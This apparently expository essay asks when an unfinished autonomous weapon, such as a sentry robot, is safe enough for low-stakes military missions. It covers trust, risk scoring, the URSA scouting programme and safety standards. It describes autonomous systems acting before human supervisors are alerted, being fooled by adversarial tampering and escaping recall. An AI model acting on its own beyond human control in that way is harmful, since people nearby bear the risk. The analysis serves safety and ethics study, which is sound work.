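# Judging when an autonomous weapon is safe enough for low-stakes military missions

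## Why anyone would send an unfinished autonomous weapon on a real mission

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action by an operator. This is nearly the wording of the US directive on such weapons, as the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) quotes it. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can stop the attack with a switch, as long as nobody has to approve the particular target.

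A developmental system is an autonomous weapon that engineers are still building, testing or changing, and that nobody has yet approved for combat. Weapons at this stage mostly stay on test ranges. Some writers on military ethics suggest that soldiers should learn when to rely on autonomous weapons by using them on real missions where little can go wrong.

A hypothetical army is developing a sentry robot to drive along a supply depot's fence and look for intruders. The army wants the finished version to fire on them without waiting for an order. Should the depot's soldiers start patrolling with the robot now, perhaps with no ammunition aboard, or wait until it is finished?

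One reason to start early is that many soldiers do not want autonomous weapons at all. Government Executive (2020) reported on a survey of 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of whom were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous weapons. David Danks, a philosopher and psychologist, pointed out in an interview, Increment's *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, that whoever deploys the weapon will answer for its failures, so militaries have good cause to avoid systems they do not really trust. In survey results published in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, Paul Lushenko found that American service members trust the machine more when it does something nonlethal, such as collecting intelligence, when humans supervise it, and when it rarely misidentifies a target. A patrol with an empty gun and a guard walking behind comes fairly close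 to those conditions, so soldiers who would refuse the finished robot might accept the patrol.

### Planning and learning

The definition covers very different machines. The Phalanx, a gun carried on warships, automatically tracks and shoots at incoming missiles, and few people would wonder why it fires. *Robots and Respect*, an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, distinguishes the Phalanx from machines that, even when they work perfectly, leave some uncertainty about what or whom they will attack and why.

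Danks and his co-author Heather Roff are interested in these less certain machines. Their slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, cover only weapons that choose and attack targets, adapt to changes in context, and make plans that go beyond an immediate goal. They thought such weapons would probably arrive in the near future.

They also warn against confusing planning with learning. A planning system works out the steps towards a goal that someone has set. It may have learned how to do this from a lot of data, but its makers can freeze the software before anyone uses it, which engineers call offline learning. A system with online learning keeps changing in use. The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and afterwards avoids brown surfaces, although nobody told it to. The change may be barely noticeable until the vehicle has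 to cross a brown field.

The sentry robot could be designed either to plan or to learn in use. A planning version might choose a new route each night to cut off someone heading for the gate, but its software would be the same on Friday as on Monday. A version that learns in use might set off a dozen false alarms over a flapping tarpaulin and then start to discount movement in that corner, including a person's. Monday's test results would then no longer describe the robot, so the guidebook treats test results for such systems as a snapshot.

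### Developmental and operational testing

Before an army accepts a weapon, it runs two kinds of test. Developmental testing checks whether the weapon works as designed. According to the National Academies' *Testing of Defense Systems in an Evolutionary Acquisition Environment* (2006), it begins with components and software, moves up to the whole system, and ends when the system seems ready for operational testing. US law, as summarized in AcqNotes' *Operational Test and Evaluation*, defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to find out whether the weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. The National Academies' description adds opposing forces, countermeasures, and users with only the training they would have in the field.

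For the sentry, a developmental test might measure how far away its camera can detect a walking adult. An operational test would put ordinary guards in charge of the sentry at three in the morning while another unit tried to break in.

A low-stakes mission with an unfinished robot has real users and a real job to do, which an operational test also tries to supply. But *Realistic Operational Conditions*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), calls for operational tests to use equipment representative of what the factory will produce, and an unfinished robot usually isn't. The mission is closer to what the 2025 guidebook calls "experimentation", in which testers try early versions of a system in realistic conditions to discover what it can and cannot do. The guidebook tells them to accept and document higher technical risk. However, the purpose of an experiment is to produce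 knowledge, while a mission such as guarding a depot has to be done whether or not anyone learns from it.

Testing and use also overlap more than they used to. The guidebook describes a move from sequential test stages to testing that runs from the first prototypes until after soldiers have the system. The Defense Science Board (2024), which advises the Pentagon, likewise wants testing to continue into training and operations. This is mostly because developers may update the software weekly or even daily, so soldiers who wait for a finished version could wait a long time.

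### Why reliability is not enough

Roff and Danks begin with ordinary equipment. A soldier needs a rifle or a truck to be predictable and reliable. In their slides, they call this "thin" trust, meaning that the soldier knows *what* the equipment will do, at least in known contexts. A rifle also jams for a reason, but the reason is mechanical.

Soldiers need more than this from one another. Battlefield situations change quickly and training cannot cover them all, so a soldier will sooner or later have to rely on a comrade in circumstances neither has seen before. Past behaviour is then a poor guide, and it helps more to know *why* the comrade acts. Someone who knows what a corporal cares about and is trying to achieve can make a decent guess at what the corporal will do in a flooded village, even if no exercise included one. Trust based on this knowledge is "thick" trust, and it carries over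 to new situations.

An autonomous weapon of the planning kind fits neither case. It can do new things in familiar places and adapt to unfamiliar ones, so its behavior is hard to predict. It has no human beliefs, desires or reasons, so soldiers are also unlikely to know why it acts as it does. Danks's example in the interview is a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person giving the order does not know how the robot will move through the room or what it will classify as hostile. The slides conclude that more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future, and call this conclusion paradoxical.

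In its abstract, *Trust but Verify* (Roff and Danks, 2018) also says that the ways militaries now buy, train with and deploy weapons rule out thick trust, the deeper kind. If thin trust is not enough and thick trust is unavailable, a soldier currently has no way to trust an autonomous weapon.

According to the abstract, the deeper trust rests on the weapon's "values, beliefs, and dispositions", but according to the slides, the weapon doesn't have beliefs of the human sort. Danks's interview suggests a less mysterious reading, that the soldier needs to know what the system prioritizes and which actions it has available. For example, a guard might know whether a sentry robot puts completing its round ahead of keeping its distance from people. The guard could then predict something useful about how the robot would behave on a night unlike any in training, without supposing that it believes anything.

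Not everyone accepts that soldiers need to know why. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that people can trust an AI system by having certain expectations of its behaviour, without reference to its intentions or morality. This is much closer to thin trust, although the paper adds that performance and reliability are not enough and that military organisation and leadership must also change.

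Wood (2026) objects more directly in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, citing Roff and Danks's article as an example of a somewhat simplistic treatment of trust. People trust one another without seeing into each other's minds. Familiarity often leads pet owners to trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows far more about why animals behave as they do. Using Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman's division of trust into four aspects (reliable, capable, ethical and sincere), Wood argues that a machine whose workings nobody can follow could still earn the first three if it performed well under enough varied conditions and held back whenever a target was unclear.

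This objection seems right as far as it goes, because well-founded trust often rests on long acquaintance, without a theory of the other party's reasons. But it is a weaker answer to the worry about new situations. Wood also says that people who are truly familiar with a dog or a machine know they cannot be sure how it will behave in a novel environment. Familiarity helps the handler judge when to restrain it, which is valuable. Roff and Danks, however, wanted a reason to rely on the weapon in unfamiliar situations, and long acquaintance may not provide one.

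### Three remedies

Roff and Danks propose three changes and suggest that armies may need all of them.

The first is a specialist handler, a soldier who knows the machine roughly as a dog handler knows a dog. Wood has since worked out this role in detail. Handlers would be present while engineers train the system, would try to trick or break it, and would refuse to release it when the conditions looked wrong. They would also stay involved in repairs and retraining. Wood admits the analogy has limits. A dog's mistake is usually its own, while many machines can share the same software fault. People also get attached to robots, and Wood repeats a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve one.

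The next idea in the slides is to train the full unit with the weapon, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. This would familiarize more than one specialist with the weapon, which matters because the guard at the gate has to work near it even when its handler is asleep. The slides give the idea a single line and do not define "low-stakes" or specify whether the weapon on such a mission would be finished.

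The last remedy is a new development and acquisition process, so that everyone involved understands the weapons and their uses. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a British defence training card on the 2018 article, gives a different list: better operator training, transparent design and continuous evaluation. It omits the handler and the shared missions.

Together, these remedies come close to requiring that soldiers use the weapon before it is finished. If development is supposed to leave soldiers understanding the system, they have to be involved before development ends. Wood makes the same point about handlers, who need to have seen the machine's mistakes during training to recognise the conditions that produce them. Early use also allows practical fixes, because a guard who finds in the second month that the robot blocks the ambulance gate can still get the design changed.

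### Judging safety before trust exists

The missions are meant to build trust in the robot, but someone has to send it on the first one before there is any. *Toward a Balanced Approach*, an article on military policy and the technical community, lists the certification of developmental autonomous systems before their use as one of the issues the field faces. If certifying the robot for its first patrol required the kind of trust that only patrols can produce, it could never be sent on one.

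Driving instructors face a similar problem. Beginners have to drive before they have a licence, but testing them on a motorway would be dangerous, so the instructor starts in an empty car park, with a second brake pedal. The instructor only needs to believe that nothing terrible will happen if the learner drives badly for the next hour, not that the learner drives well, and the car park and the pedal provide most of the evidence for that belief.

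Before the finished sentry robot guards the depot with live ammunition, someone must have grounds to think it will treat people acceptably in situations nobody foresaw. Tonight's patrol along the fence requires only grounds to think that this version, driving slowly on this route without ammunition, is unlikely to injure anyone seriously. Braking tests, the robot's weight and a look at who uses the path all help in judging that risk, and all are available before the robot sets out. The reasoning is therefore not circular, because the first patrol requires less evidence than combat does.

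It would be unwise to base the judgement about tonight's patrol on a prediction of what the robot will do, even at a familiar fence. A commander can choose the patrol because the place and the task are well known, so it looks like a case for what Roff and Danks call thin trust, which works in known contexts. But they also say in their slides that these weapons can behave in new ways in known contexts.

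The decision to send the robot is safer if it rests on what the robot cannot do. Without ammunition, it cannot shoot anyone, whatever target the software selects. McFarland's *Reconciling Trust and Control* describes two ways of framing the relationship between people and AI systems. Discussions of trust accept some uncertainty about what the system might do, while legal discussions more often focus on control, meaning whether responsible people can reliably guide the system's behaviour. The first patrol can rely on this kind of control while trust is still missing.

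The Department of Defense distinguishes trust, which is personal and varies from one human to the next, from trustworthiness, a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. Whoever approves the first patrol is making a claim about the robot's trustworthiness in one setting, so the guards walking beside it need not trust it yet.

Low-stakes missions let an army use an unfinished weapon with less evidence that it is safe, but this solution can fail. If a robot patrolling with an empty gun could raise a false alarm that brings armed soldiers running at a delivery driver, the patrol is more dangerous than it looks and needs more evidence. If the software keeps learning between the test and the patrol, some of the evidence applies to an earlier version. A mission safe enough to need hardly any evidence may also teach soldiers very little about the weapon they will later fight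 beside. An officer who wants the missions to be useful will therefore be tempted to make them harder while still calling them low-stakes.

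## What makes a mission low-stakes

A low-stakes mission can be defined as a real military task in which the worst credible failure would cause little harm. The term needs a definition that someone else can check, because otherwise an officer could call any mission low-stakes and send an unfinished weapon almost anywhere.

A failure is credible if someone can describe how it would happen with the equipment and people actually present. ATP 5-19, the U.S. Army's 2021 manual on risk management, has planners name a source, a mechanism and an outcome, such as a wet road, a vehicle that hydroplanes, and a collision with a tree. With an autonomous weapon, the source may be a bad decision by the software. Because the software is unfinished, planners should assume that it could choose anything the hardware can do. A wheeled robot without ammunition could therefore still drive into a person.

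The Army asks planners to estimate the consequences they *expect*, based on similar accidents in the past. This works for trucks, because armies have a century of truck accidents to draw on. A new type of robot has hardly any accident history, so the expected consequence would be mostly a guess, and it is safer to plan for the worst credible one.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) uses a similar idea called "damage potential", which is the damage an autonomous system could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. This depends on the task, the setting and how long correction takes. Scharre compares a self-driving car on a closed track with one on a city street full of pedestrians. The car might be equally likely to fail in both places, but it could do more damage on the street.

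### Rare failures, small wars and unarmed machines

A mission can be high-stakes even if failure is unlikely. The U.S. Army has planners estimate probability and severity separately, and its table for combining them rates a possible death as at least medium risk, even when planners consider it "unlikely", the lowest of five probability grades. The Army manual's example of an unlikely event is ammunition exploding in its container during transport. Nobody yet has a good estimate of how often an unfinished weapon fails, so the claim that it rarely fails is the least supported part of the argument that a mission is low-stakes.

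A low-stakes mission is also different from a low-intensity conflict, which is a whole war and not a task within it. A night raid in a small war can kill a family, while a forklift in a warehouse far behind the front of a large war mostly threatens people standing next to it. Small conflicts can also grow. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) argues that autonomous weapons make low-intensity conflicts between well-matched rivals more likely, and that these conflicts may escalate into wider war.

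Peacetime doesn't guarantee low stakes either. The Army finds hazards in garrisons, in training and in off-duty activities, and armies have killed people by accident in exercises. In some ways peace raises the stakes, because more civilians are around and a stray shot across a border could start a war.

An unarmed machine can still run someone over, and other people may use the intelligence it collects to decide where to shoot. Yet unarmed equipment is probably what people are most inclined to treat as low-stakes, since Lushenko's survey found greater trust in nonlethal machines.

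### Six properties to check

The sentry robot at the supply depot weighs 500 kg and runs on wheels. For its first patrols, the army has replaced its gun with a harmless laser of the kind soldiers use in training to register hits on sensors. The robot still selects targets and fires the laser at them, so its engineers can count the people it would have shot. It patrols the fenced depot 500 times a year, and workers sometimes cross its path.

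*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021) collects 565 questions about the risks of autonomous systems, sorted into 13 groups and intended as a checklist for commanders before operations. A depot commander with a patrol tonight needs a shorter list, and six properties largely determine the stakes of a mission.

Judging a mission's stakes starts with identifying everyone the system could reach if it ignored its orders, not just the people on its planned route. For the sentry, that includes guards, warehouse workers and delivery drivers. It also includes the children at a school down the road, unless the gate is shut and the fence would stop a 500 kg vehicle.

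The stakes also depend on how much energy the system carries. A live weapon is usually the largest source, and the army has removed it, but the robot's movement and battery remain. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed, so at a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second the robot carries about 560 joules, roughly as much as a 75 kg adult running at nearly 4 metres per second. Doubling the robot's speed quadruples its kinetic energy to 2,250 joules. A battery fire on bare concrete is a nuisance, but next to fuel drums it could burn down the depot.

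The stakes also depend on whether anyone can undo an error. If the robot knocks over a stack of pallets, someone can restack them in an afternoon, but if it crushes a person's foot, the foot may never heal properly. An operator can withdraw a false alarm, but only until someone acts on it. Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues (2026) draw a similar line in *Trust Before Autonomy* for AI systems that map disasters from satellite images. They would let such a system work without approval only on minor jobs, such as screening out cloudy images, where mistakes do little harm and people discover them quickly.

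An enemy who can interfere with a weapon will look for its worst failure and try to cause it. In the Increment interview, Danks gave the example of tape on a stop sign, which can make a self-driving car's software read the sign as a speed limit without anyone touching the car. Danks also warned that an adversary will try very hard to press any off button the weapon has. At a guarded depot in peacetime, the most likely opponent is a thief, who might learn that the robot ignores people carrying large boxes. With no ammunition aboard, even someone who took full control of the robot would gain only a heavy, slow vehicle, though that could still hurt somebody.

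It is hard to see how an error at a depot deep inside the army's own country could provoke another state. For a ship or a border vehicle, the risk of provocation can be the most serious of the six considerations.

The last property is how long and how far the system acts without supervision. Scharre points out that even a supervisor who can intervene needs time to understand that something is wrong, on top of any delay in communications. Suppose a guard walks behind the robot with a stop button and takes two seconds to react. At walking pace, the robot covers three metres in that time, enough to reach a nearby worker. If the guard is instead watching five screens from across the depot, the robot could travel much farther before the guard stops it. Loitering weapons are an extreme case because they can circle for long periods with no human oversight, and Danks noted that their operators may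 be unable to call them back.

The number of patrols isn't on this list because the worst outcome is the same for one patrol as for 500, although it is more likely to happen over 500. Adding machines can make the worst outcome worse. Scharre warns that copies of a weapon may share a fault and fail together, so ten sentries could do more damage in one night than one could.

### Whether good scores can make up for a bad one

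If each property is given a score and the scores are added up, a mission can get a low total despite a very high score on one property. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Risk Calculation Worksheet*, which is for crews going to sea, uses this method. The crew scores six elements, including supervision, planning and the environment, from 0 to 10, and a total of up to 23 is green, or low risk. A crew that gave the environment a 10 and everything else a 2 would get 20, so its mission would be green even in the most dangerous conditions the form can record.

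The Coast Guard worksheet puts the crew's discussion above the numbers. An older Coast Guard instruction, *Encl. (1) to COMDTINST 3500.3*, called for a second assessment of any element that looked too high. The service replaced that instruction with *Risk Management (RM)* (2018), which requires an overall rating of low, medium or high. A form for the newer method, in the U.S. Coast Guard Auxiliary's *Risk Management forms before departure* (2020), tells crews to consider how important each element is and how the elements interact.

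Under the U.S. Army's stricter rule, the risk of a mission is at least as high as the risk of its worst remaining hazard, no matter how safe its other features are. Several small hazards together may raise it further.

Applying this rule directly to the six properties, though, would forbid too much. A heavy robot in a locked, empty hall scores badly on energy, but it can't hurt anyone, because harm requires both the energy and a person within reach. The good score for the empty hall reflects a condition that removes the danger behind the bad score for energy. An equally good score for supervision wouldn't remove the danger of a robot with a live gun, because the bullet arrives before even an excellent supervisor can react.

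A bad score on any factor should disqualify the mission unless someone can explain how it could lead to serious harm and show what would prevent that. The safeguard has to work even if the software makes the worst possible choice. Better scores on other factors count only if they affect the same path to harm. This is less tidy than adding up scores, and two officers may disagree about whether such a path exists, but they can inspect the safeguard in question, such as a fence or a brake.

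The Coast Guard also had a formula that multiplied severity, probability and exposure. It correctly gives a risk of zero when there is no exposure. But a deadly hazard can fall in the "slight" band if the planner gives it a low enough probability, and for an unfinished weapon that probability is largely guesswork.

### Harm through what other people do

Direct harm is injury or damage that the system physically causes through its weapon, movement or debris. Indirect harm results from what others do because of the system, such as a strike based on its false report. Scouting can cause severe indirect harm, though an officer looking for a safe first job for an unfinished machine will probably think of it because it seems to involve little direct harm.

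A useful test case is Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It aimed to use drones, ground robots and fixed sensors to tell hostile people from innocent ones in a city before American troops met them. Owen Daniels and Brian Williams, who worked on the programme's legal and ethical side, wrote in the War on the Rocks article *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* that URSA was "not a weapons system" and would move ahead of a patrol.

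Route Fifty's *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018) describes DARPA's own example, in which a person walks towards an overseas military base away from the usual footpaths. A drone with a loudspeaker gives a warning, and the person runs into a building. When the person leaves by another door and continues towards the base, a second drone drops a nonlethal flash-bang device at a safe distance and gives a sterner warning. A third flies directly in front of the person and shines an eye-safe laser. The system alerts its human supervisor only after the third drone has acted.

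The flash-bang can already cause direct harm if the drone misjudges the "safe distance." In Defense One's *Can AI and autonomous systems detect hostile intent?* (2019), DARPA's Philip Root said that the autonomy would never do this sort of thing on its own. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier example, in which the supervisor hears about the flash-bang afterwards. Root may have been describing a changed design, or he may not have counted drones under a human's general supervision as acting on their own.

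Now suppose the person is a deaf shopkeeper taking a short cut. The shopkeeper doesn't respond to two warnings, flinches at the bang and keeps walking. The system reports a probable threat to a patrol that is about to turn the corner. Root wanted soldiers to have this information before deciding whether to fire, and compared their problem to that of soldiers at a checkpoint who have about 15 seconds to decide whether a speeding van carries explosives or children. If a soldier shoots the shopkeeper, the mission was not low-stakes, even though the scout caused no direct harm.

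Even when a soldier makes the final decision, people can catch the scout's mistakes only if one of them has separate information and enough time to use it. DARPA's programme summary, *Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy*, states that humans make the final decision on whether to escalate. Lewis (2018) adds in *AI and Autonomy in War* that militaries use such systems within a larger process for using force, and that critics often forget this. But a soldier in that process with 15 seconds and a report of a "threat" has neither separate information nor enough time to use it. Lewis has a similar worry, that AI could make targeting decisions more opaque, as in "signature strikes", where attackers choose people by their pattern of behavior without knowing who they are.

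Root's better argument was that soldiers without the system also meet civilians unexpectedly and sometimes kill them. The system would make mistakes, Root said, but "it'll be better than the nothing we have now." This could well be true, but it would show that the mission was worth its risk, not that its stakes were low. An army can have excellent reasons to undertake a high-stakes mission, but it should still demand the evidence that high stakes require.

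Armies look for low-stakes missions in places with few enemies, where nearly every alarm will be about somebody harmless. According to The National Interest's *The Pentagon Has a Plan to Use Robots to Patrol Cities*, URSA's first-phase goal was to pick out 12 of 20 combatants in an area that also held 20 civilians. If the system managed this and wrongly flagged three of the civilians, one report in five would be false. On a street with one combatant and 200 civilians, the same error rates would produce about 50 false reports for every true one.

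The scout's mission can become low-stakes if nobody with a weapon acts on its reports. Angelidis and colleagues recommend a stage like this for disaster mapping, in which the system runs during real events but its operators withhold its results and compare them with those of human analysts. This would not help a patrol that needs the scout tonight. A less drastic option is to require the system to consult an operator before it labels anyone. Daniels and Williams note that the law of war treats people of unknown status as civilians, so an uncertain system would have to check with an operator before doing anything that might cause a person disproportionate harm.

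Similarly, the sentry robot's alarm should go to a guard who checks the camera picture before anyone armed sets off. The robot could also miss an intruder. Guards who get used to it may stop watching the fence themselves, and a missed intruder would then leave the depot less safe than it was before the trial. Keeping the usual guard patrols would prevent that, though the robot would then save no labour at first.

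### Whether a moving machine can be free of direct risk

Almost no machine that moves near people literally poses "no risk of direct harm." A small drone can fall on someone's head. At walking pace, the sentry robot has 560 joules of kinetic energy, about as much as a running adult, but an adult who bumps into someone bounces off, while the robot's motors may keep pushing. If a worker is between the 500 kg robot and a parked truck, the robot can crush the worker's chest even at quite a low speed.

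The phrase is literally true only if nobody can be within the machine's reach, as in the locked hall. Armies that insisted on zero direct risk would therefore rule out nearly every mission Roff and Danks had in mind, because soldiers have to be near the machine to get used to it.

The depot patrol as described so far is not low-stakes. Removing the gun has dealt with the worst outcome, but a worker could still die. The army could keep workers off the route during patrols, which would be simple but would make the trial less realistic. Or it could fit an independent stop, a separate device that halts the robot when it breaks a limit, regardless of the main software's commands, such as a pressure-sensitive bumper wired straight to the brakes. A death would then require two failures, one of them in a simple device that engineers can test thousands of times.

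Judging whether the patrol is low-stakes requires estimating how likely the stop is to fail, but not how often the unfinished software makes mistakes. If the robot is slow and its stop is well tested, the worst credible outcome is something like a bad bruise, and the patrol counts as low-stakes. The standard for reasonable safety determines how small the remaining chance of a serious injury has to be.

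Under a strict reading of the Army's table, the patrol is still medium risk because someone could die. By that standard, so are the depot's forklifts and every truck that comes through the gate. That rating seems fair for forklifts, which suggests that "low-stakes" should mean roughly the level of risk a careful workplace already accepts from heavy machinery, without the added dangers of a weapon.

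### Four cases near the boundary

**An armed drone boat in empty water** is the best candidate for a low-stakes mission with live ammunition. Scharre thought in 2016 that militaries could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully in limited situations without civilians, such as undersea, if they restricted the weapons enough in time and space. A boat that stops obeying orders and runs at 20 knots for three hours can end up 60 nautical miles away, and its gun reaches further still. The water therefore has to stay empty for the whole mission, out to the farthest point the boat or its gunfire could reach before someone stopped it. A traffic map would not show a fishing boat that had switched off its transponder to hide a good fishing spot. The mission could qualify in a closed naval zone under constant radar watch, with a separate device that locks the gun at the boundary. But those conditions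 would resemble a test range, and the navy would have to ask what real job the boat was doing there.

A supply convoy on a public road is a poor place to begin, even though self-driving trucks full of rations are unarmed and driving them is dull. A 20-tonne truck at 80 kilometres per hour carries nearly 5 million joules, almost 9,000 times as much as the sentry at walking pace. It could hit ordinary drivers and cyclists, who have had no briefing and have not agreed to take part. The Army already lists heavy civilian traffic as a hazard to convoys with human drivers. If every truck runs the same software, the second may repeat the first one's mistake. A human in each cab would help, but a driver with nothing to do for hours may react too late. The same trucks could do a low-stakes job by moving crates around a closed yard at walking pace, with the same kind of stop as the sentry.

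A counter-drone gun at a home base could do harm that nobody could undo, though people might accept it because the setting is familiar, the purpose is defensive and the intended targets are machines. The gun has live ammunition, rounds that miss come down somewhere, and the software could mistake a rescue helicopter for a drone. Supervision doesn't remove these risks, because the gun has to fire within seconds to be of any use. Scharre's extreme case is a weapon that keeps attacking the wrong targets until its magazine is empty. Even when people control the trigger, guns go off by accident often enough that the Army uses unintentional discharges as an example of a "likely" event, one it would expect to happen at some point in about 1,000 exposures. The base could let the system track drones with the gun unloaded and record what it would have shot. That would be low-stakes as long as the system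 did not send its tracks to another gun that was loaded.

**A border patrol near a rival's forces.** An unarmed vehicle patrols a desert border where the only people for miles are a few soldiers on the other side. Its risk of direct harm is low, lower than that of the sentry in its busy depot. But it could misread its position and cross the border, or point its training laser at a guard post, where the soldiers can't tell it from a laser that aims a missile. They may then fire at the vehicle, and troops on this side may fire back. The rival could also cause a crossing deliberately, for example by interfering with the vehicle's navigation, and then display the captured vehicle as proof of an incursion.

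BABL AI's *AI Enabled Weapons and Just Preparation for War* (2023) warns that automation in situations that call for human judgement can turn a low-level crisis into an armed conflict. An apology might undo the error, but only if the rival believes it, and a government would also blame the software for a deliberate probe. This risk of escalation alone should disqualify the border patrol as a low-stakes mission. A soldier supervising from inside the vehicle could correct errors sooner, but the other side could capture or kill that soldier. Moving the route 50 kilometres back from the border would prevent escalation much more reliably, although the army would learn less about how the vehicle behaves at a border.

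## How safe is reasonably safe

Even with an independent stop, the sentry robot could seriously injure someone. The bumper switch might corrode, and on the same night the software might drive the robot at a worker. The robot is reasonably safe if such an injury is unlikely enough, and somebody has to decide how unlikely that is. Armies and regulators can choose from several standards, and the same robot can pass one and fail another.

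### No risk, or as little as practicable

A ban on all risk would stop the depot's ordinary work as well as the trial. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a guide from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, puts a person's background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime. Electricity accounts for roughly 1 in a million.

Zero risk is a sensible standard for a particular hazard that can be removed completely. The sentry can't shoot anyone on its first patrols because the army has replaced its gun with a training laser. *MIL-STD-882E*, the US military's standard for system safety, has a separate grade, "eliminated", for hazards like this. A hazard can't get that grade through training, warning signs or protective clothing, so a rule that guards must unload the gun before each patrol wouldn't be enough.

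For the hazards that remain, British regulators want risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An employer has to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. A padded bumper, a speed limiter and a flashing light cost little compared with the harm of crushing a worker, so the army would have to fit them even if the robot already seemed fairly safe. Moving a danger onto other people doesn't count as removing it. If the army protected warehouse staff by sending the robot through the lorry park, it would have to weigh the added risk to drivers against the benefit, under guidance from HSE (2025).

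ALARP doesn't set an upper limit on risk, however. Suppose the robot's brakes are poor on wet concrete and the only fix is a redesign costing millions. No practicable precaution is left, so under ALARP alone the robot might be put into use with bad brakes. ALARP also works best where people already know which precautions work. Forklift operators have decades of good practice to copy, while the makers of an unfinished sentry have very little. HSE expects employers to deal only with reasonably foreseeable causes of harm. It is entirely foreseeable that unfinished software will sometimes drive the wrong way, even if nobody can predict which way or when, so employers can't use this limit as an excuse when the software does something strange.

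### A ceiling for each person

HSE therefore combines ALARP with fixed limits. Above the upper limit, a risk is unacceptable whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons. Below the lower limit, it is "broadly acceptable", and the regulator seldom asks for further reductions. In between, people may tolerate a risk in return for some benefit, provided that someone assesses it properly, keeps it ALARP and reviews it periodically.

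The upper limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and 1 in 10,000 for outsiders who have to bear a risk for the good of society. The lower limit is 1 in a million for both. HSE describes these figures as guidelines and admits that the upper ones "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, about 1 in 21,000 British construction workers died at work, far below the limit for workers. HSE also accepts that people may tolerate different risks in war than in peace, but that exception hardly applies to a depot in peacetime.

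A ceiling protects each person from bearing an extreme risk for everyone else's benefit, but it doesn't account for how many people are exposed. If a fleet of robots gave each of 10,000 people a 1 in 20,000 chance of death per year, each person's risk would be under the public limit of 1 in 10,000, yet the fleet would kill someone about every two years. (HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill 50 or more people at once.) The ceiling is also only as reliable as the risk estimate compared with it, and optimistic assumptions can bring the estimate for almost any machine under the limit.

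### Whether matching a human is enough

One possible standard sets no numerical limit on risk and requires only that the robot be no more dangerous than a competent human doing the same job. The philosophers Simpson and Müller (2015) develop a careful version of this standard in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, in reply to an argument by Robert Sparrow.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The designers aren't responsible, because they built a machine whose choices they couldn't predict. The commander isn't responsible, because the machine didn't do what the commander ordered. The machine isn't responsible either, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that if nobody is responsible for such killings, armies must not use weapons that will routinely carry them out.

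Simpson and Müller reply that people remain responsible when they entrust a task to an agent that isn't fully competent. Those who arm child soldiers are responsible for the killings that follow, and it is negligent to let a learner driver drive off alone. An army that sends out a half-competent robot is responsible in the same way.

They then ask how reliable the machine has to be, and call this required reliability its "tolerance level". For example, an engineer might have to build a bridge that lasts 100 years and carries vehicles of up to 5 tons. If the bridge falls down because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. If it falls down because someone drove a 7-ton truck across it, the driver is to blame. But if the heaviest rain in 300 years washes it away, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the extra money for a stronger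 bridge was better spent elsewhere.

If the tolerance level for autonomous weapons allows any failures, a robot could kill a civilian without anyone being to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this uncomfortable consequence. They compare it to a company selling a malaria drug that is known to make a few patients hallucinate. The company may owe those patients compensation, but it may still have been right to sell the drug.

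The obvious objection to comparing autonomous weapons with drugs is that patients choose to take a drug, whereas civilians never agreed to the robot and get nothing from it. The army that sends the robot benefits by keeping its own soldiers out of danger. On this view, the tolerance level should be "strict", so that someone is to blame for every failure.

To work out how safe is reasonably safe, Simpson and Müller extend an example from James Lenman. Each of 20 million people has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving about 20 deaths. A second nearly eliminates the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million. About 11 people die, but the million can fairly complain that their risk has gone up fivefold to protect others. A third policy eliminates the risk for half the population and reduces it to 1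 in a million for the other half. About 10 people die, and everyone is safer than before, although some gain more than others.

Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like the third policy. Civilians in a war zone are already in danger from human soldiers. If an army with robots would put them in less danger, they have a reason to accept the robots, just as villagers in a flood-prone valley have a reason to accept a dam that could burst. The tolerance level therefore requires that the robots pose less risk to non-combatants than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows.

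The second condition is stricter than ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), perhaps too strict. HSE objects to technology-based standards because they ignore cost and could make a furniture factory install the air filters of a pharmaceutical plant. Simpson and Müller's bridge would fail such a standard, because a stronger bridge was feasible but a poor use of money. ALARP seems closer to what their argument supports.

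The first condition is harder to meet at the depot. Human guards will keep patrolling during the trial, so the robot won't remove any danger they pose to workers. It will add the danger of a 500 kg vehicle to a yard that didn't have one. Unless the robot prevents some other injury, the first patrols will fail the comparison with human guards however well it drives.

The result also depends on which human we compare the machine with. A guard driving a small utility vehicle might occasionally crush someone, which a guard on foot almost never does. In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, the philosopher Nathan Wood rejects direct comparisons between machines and humans, and proposes comparing people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones. This is an improvement, because an operator can make a mediocre machine safer or a good one more dangerous. At the depot, it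 means comparing guards who have a robot with guards who don't, and the latter are very likely safer to be near.

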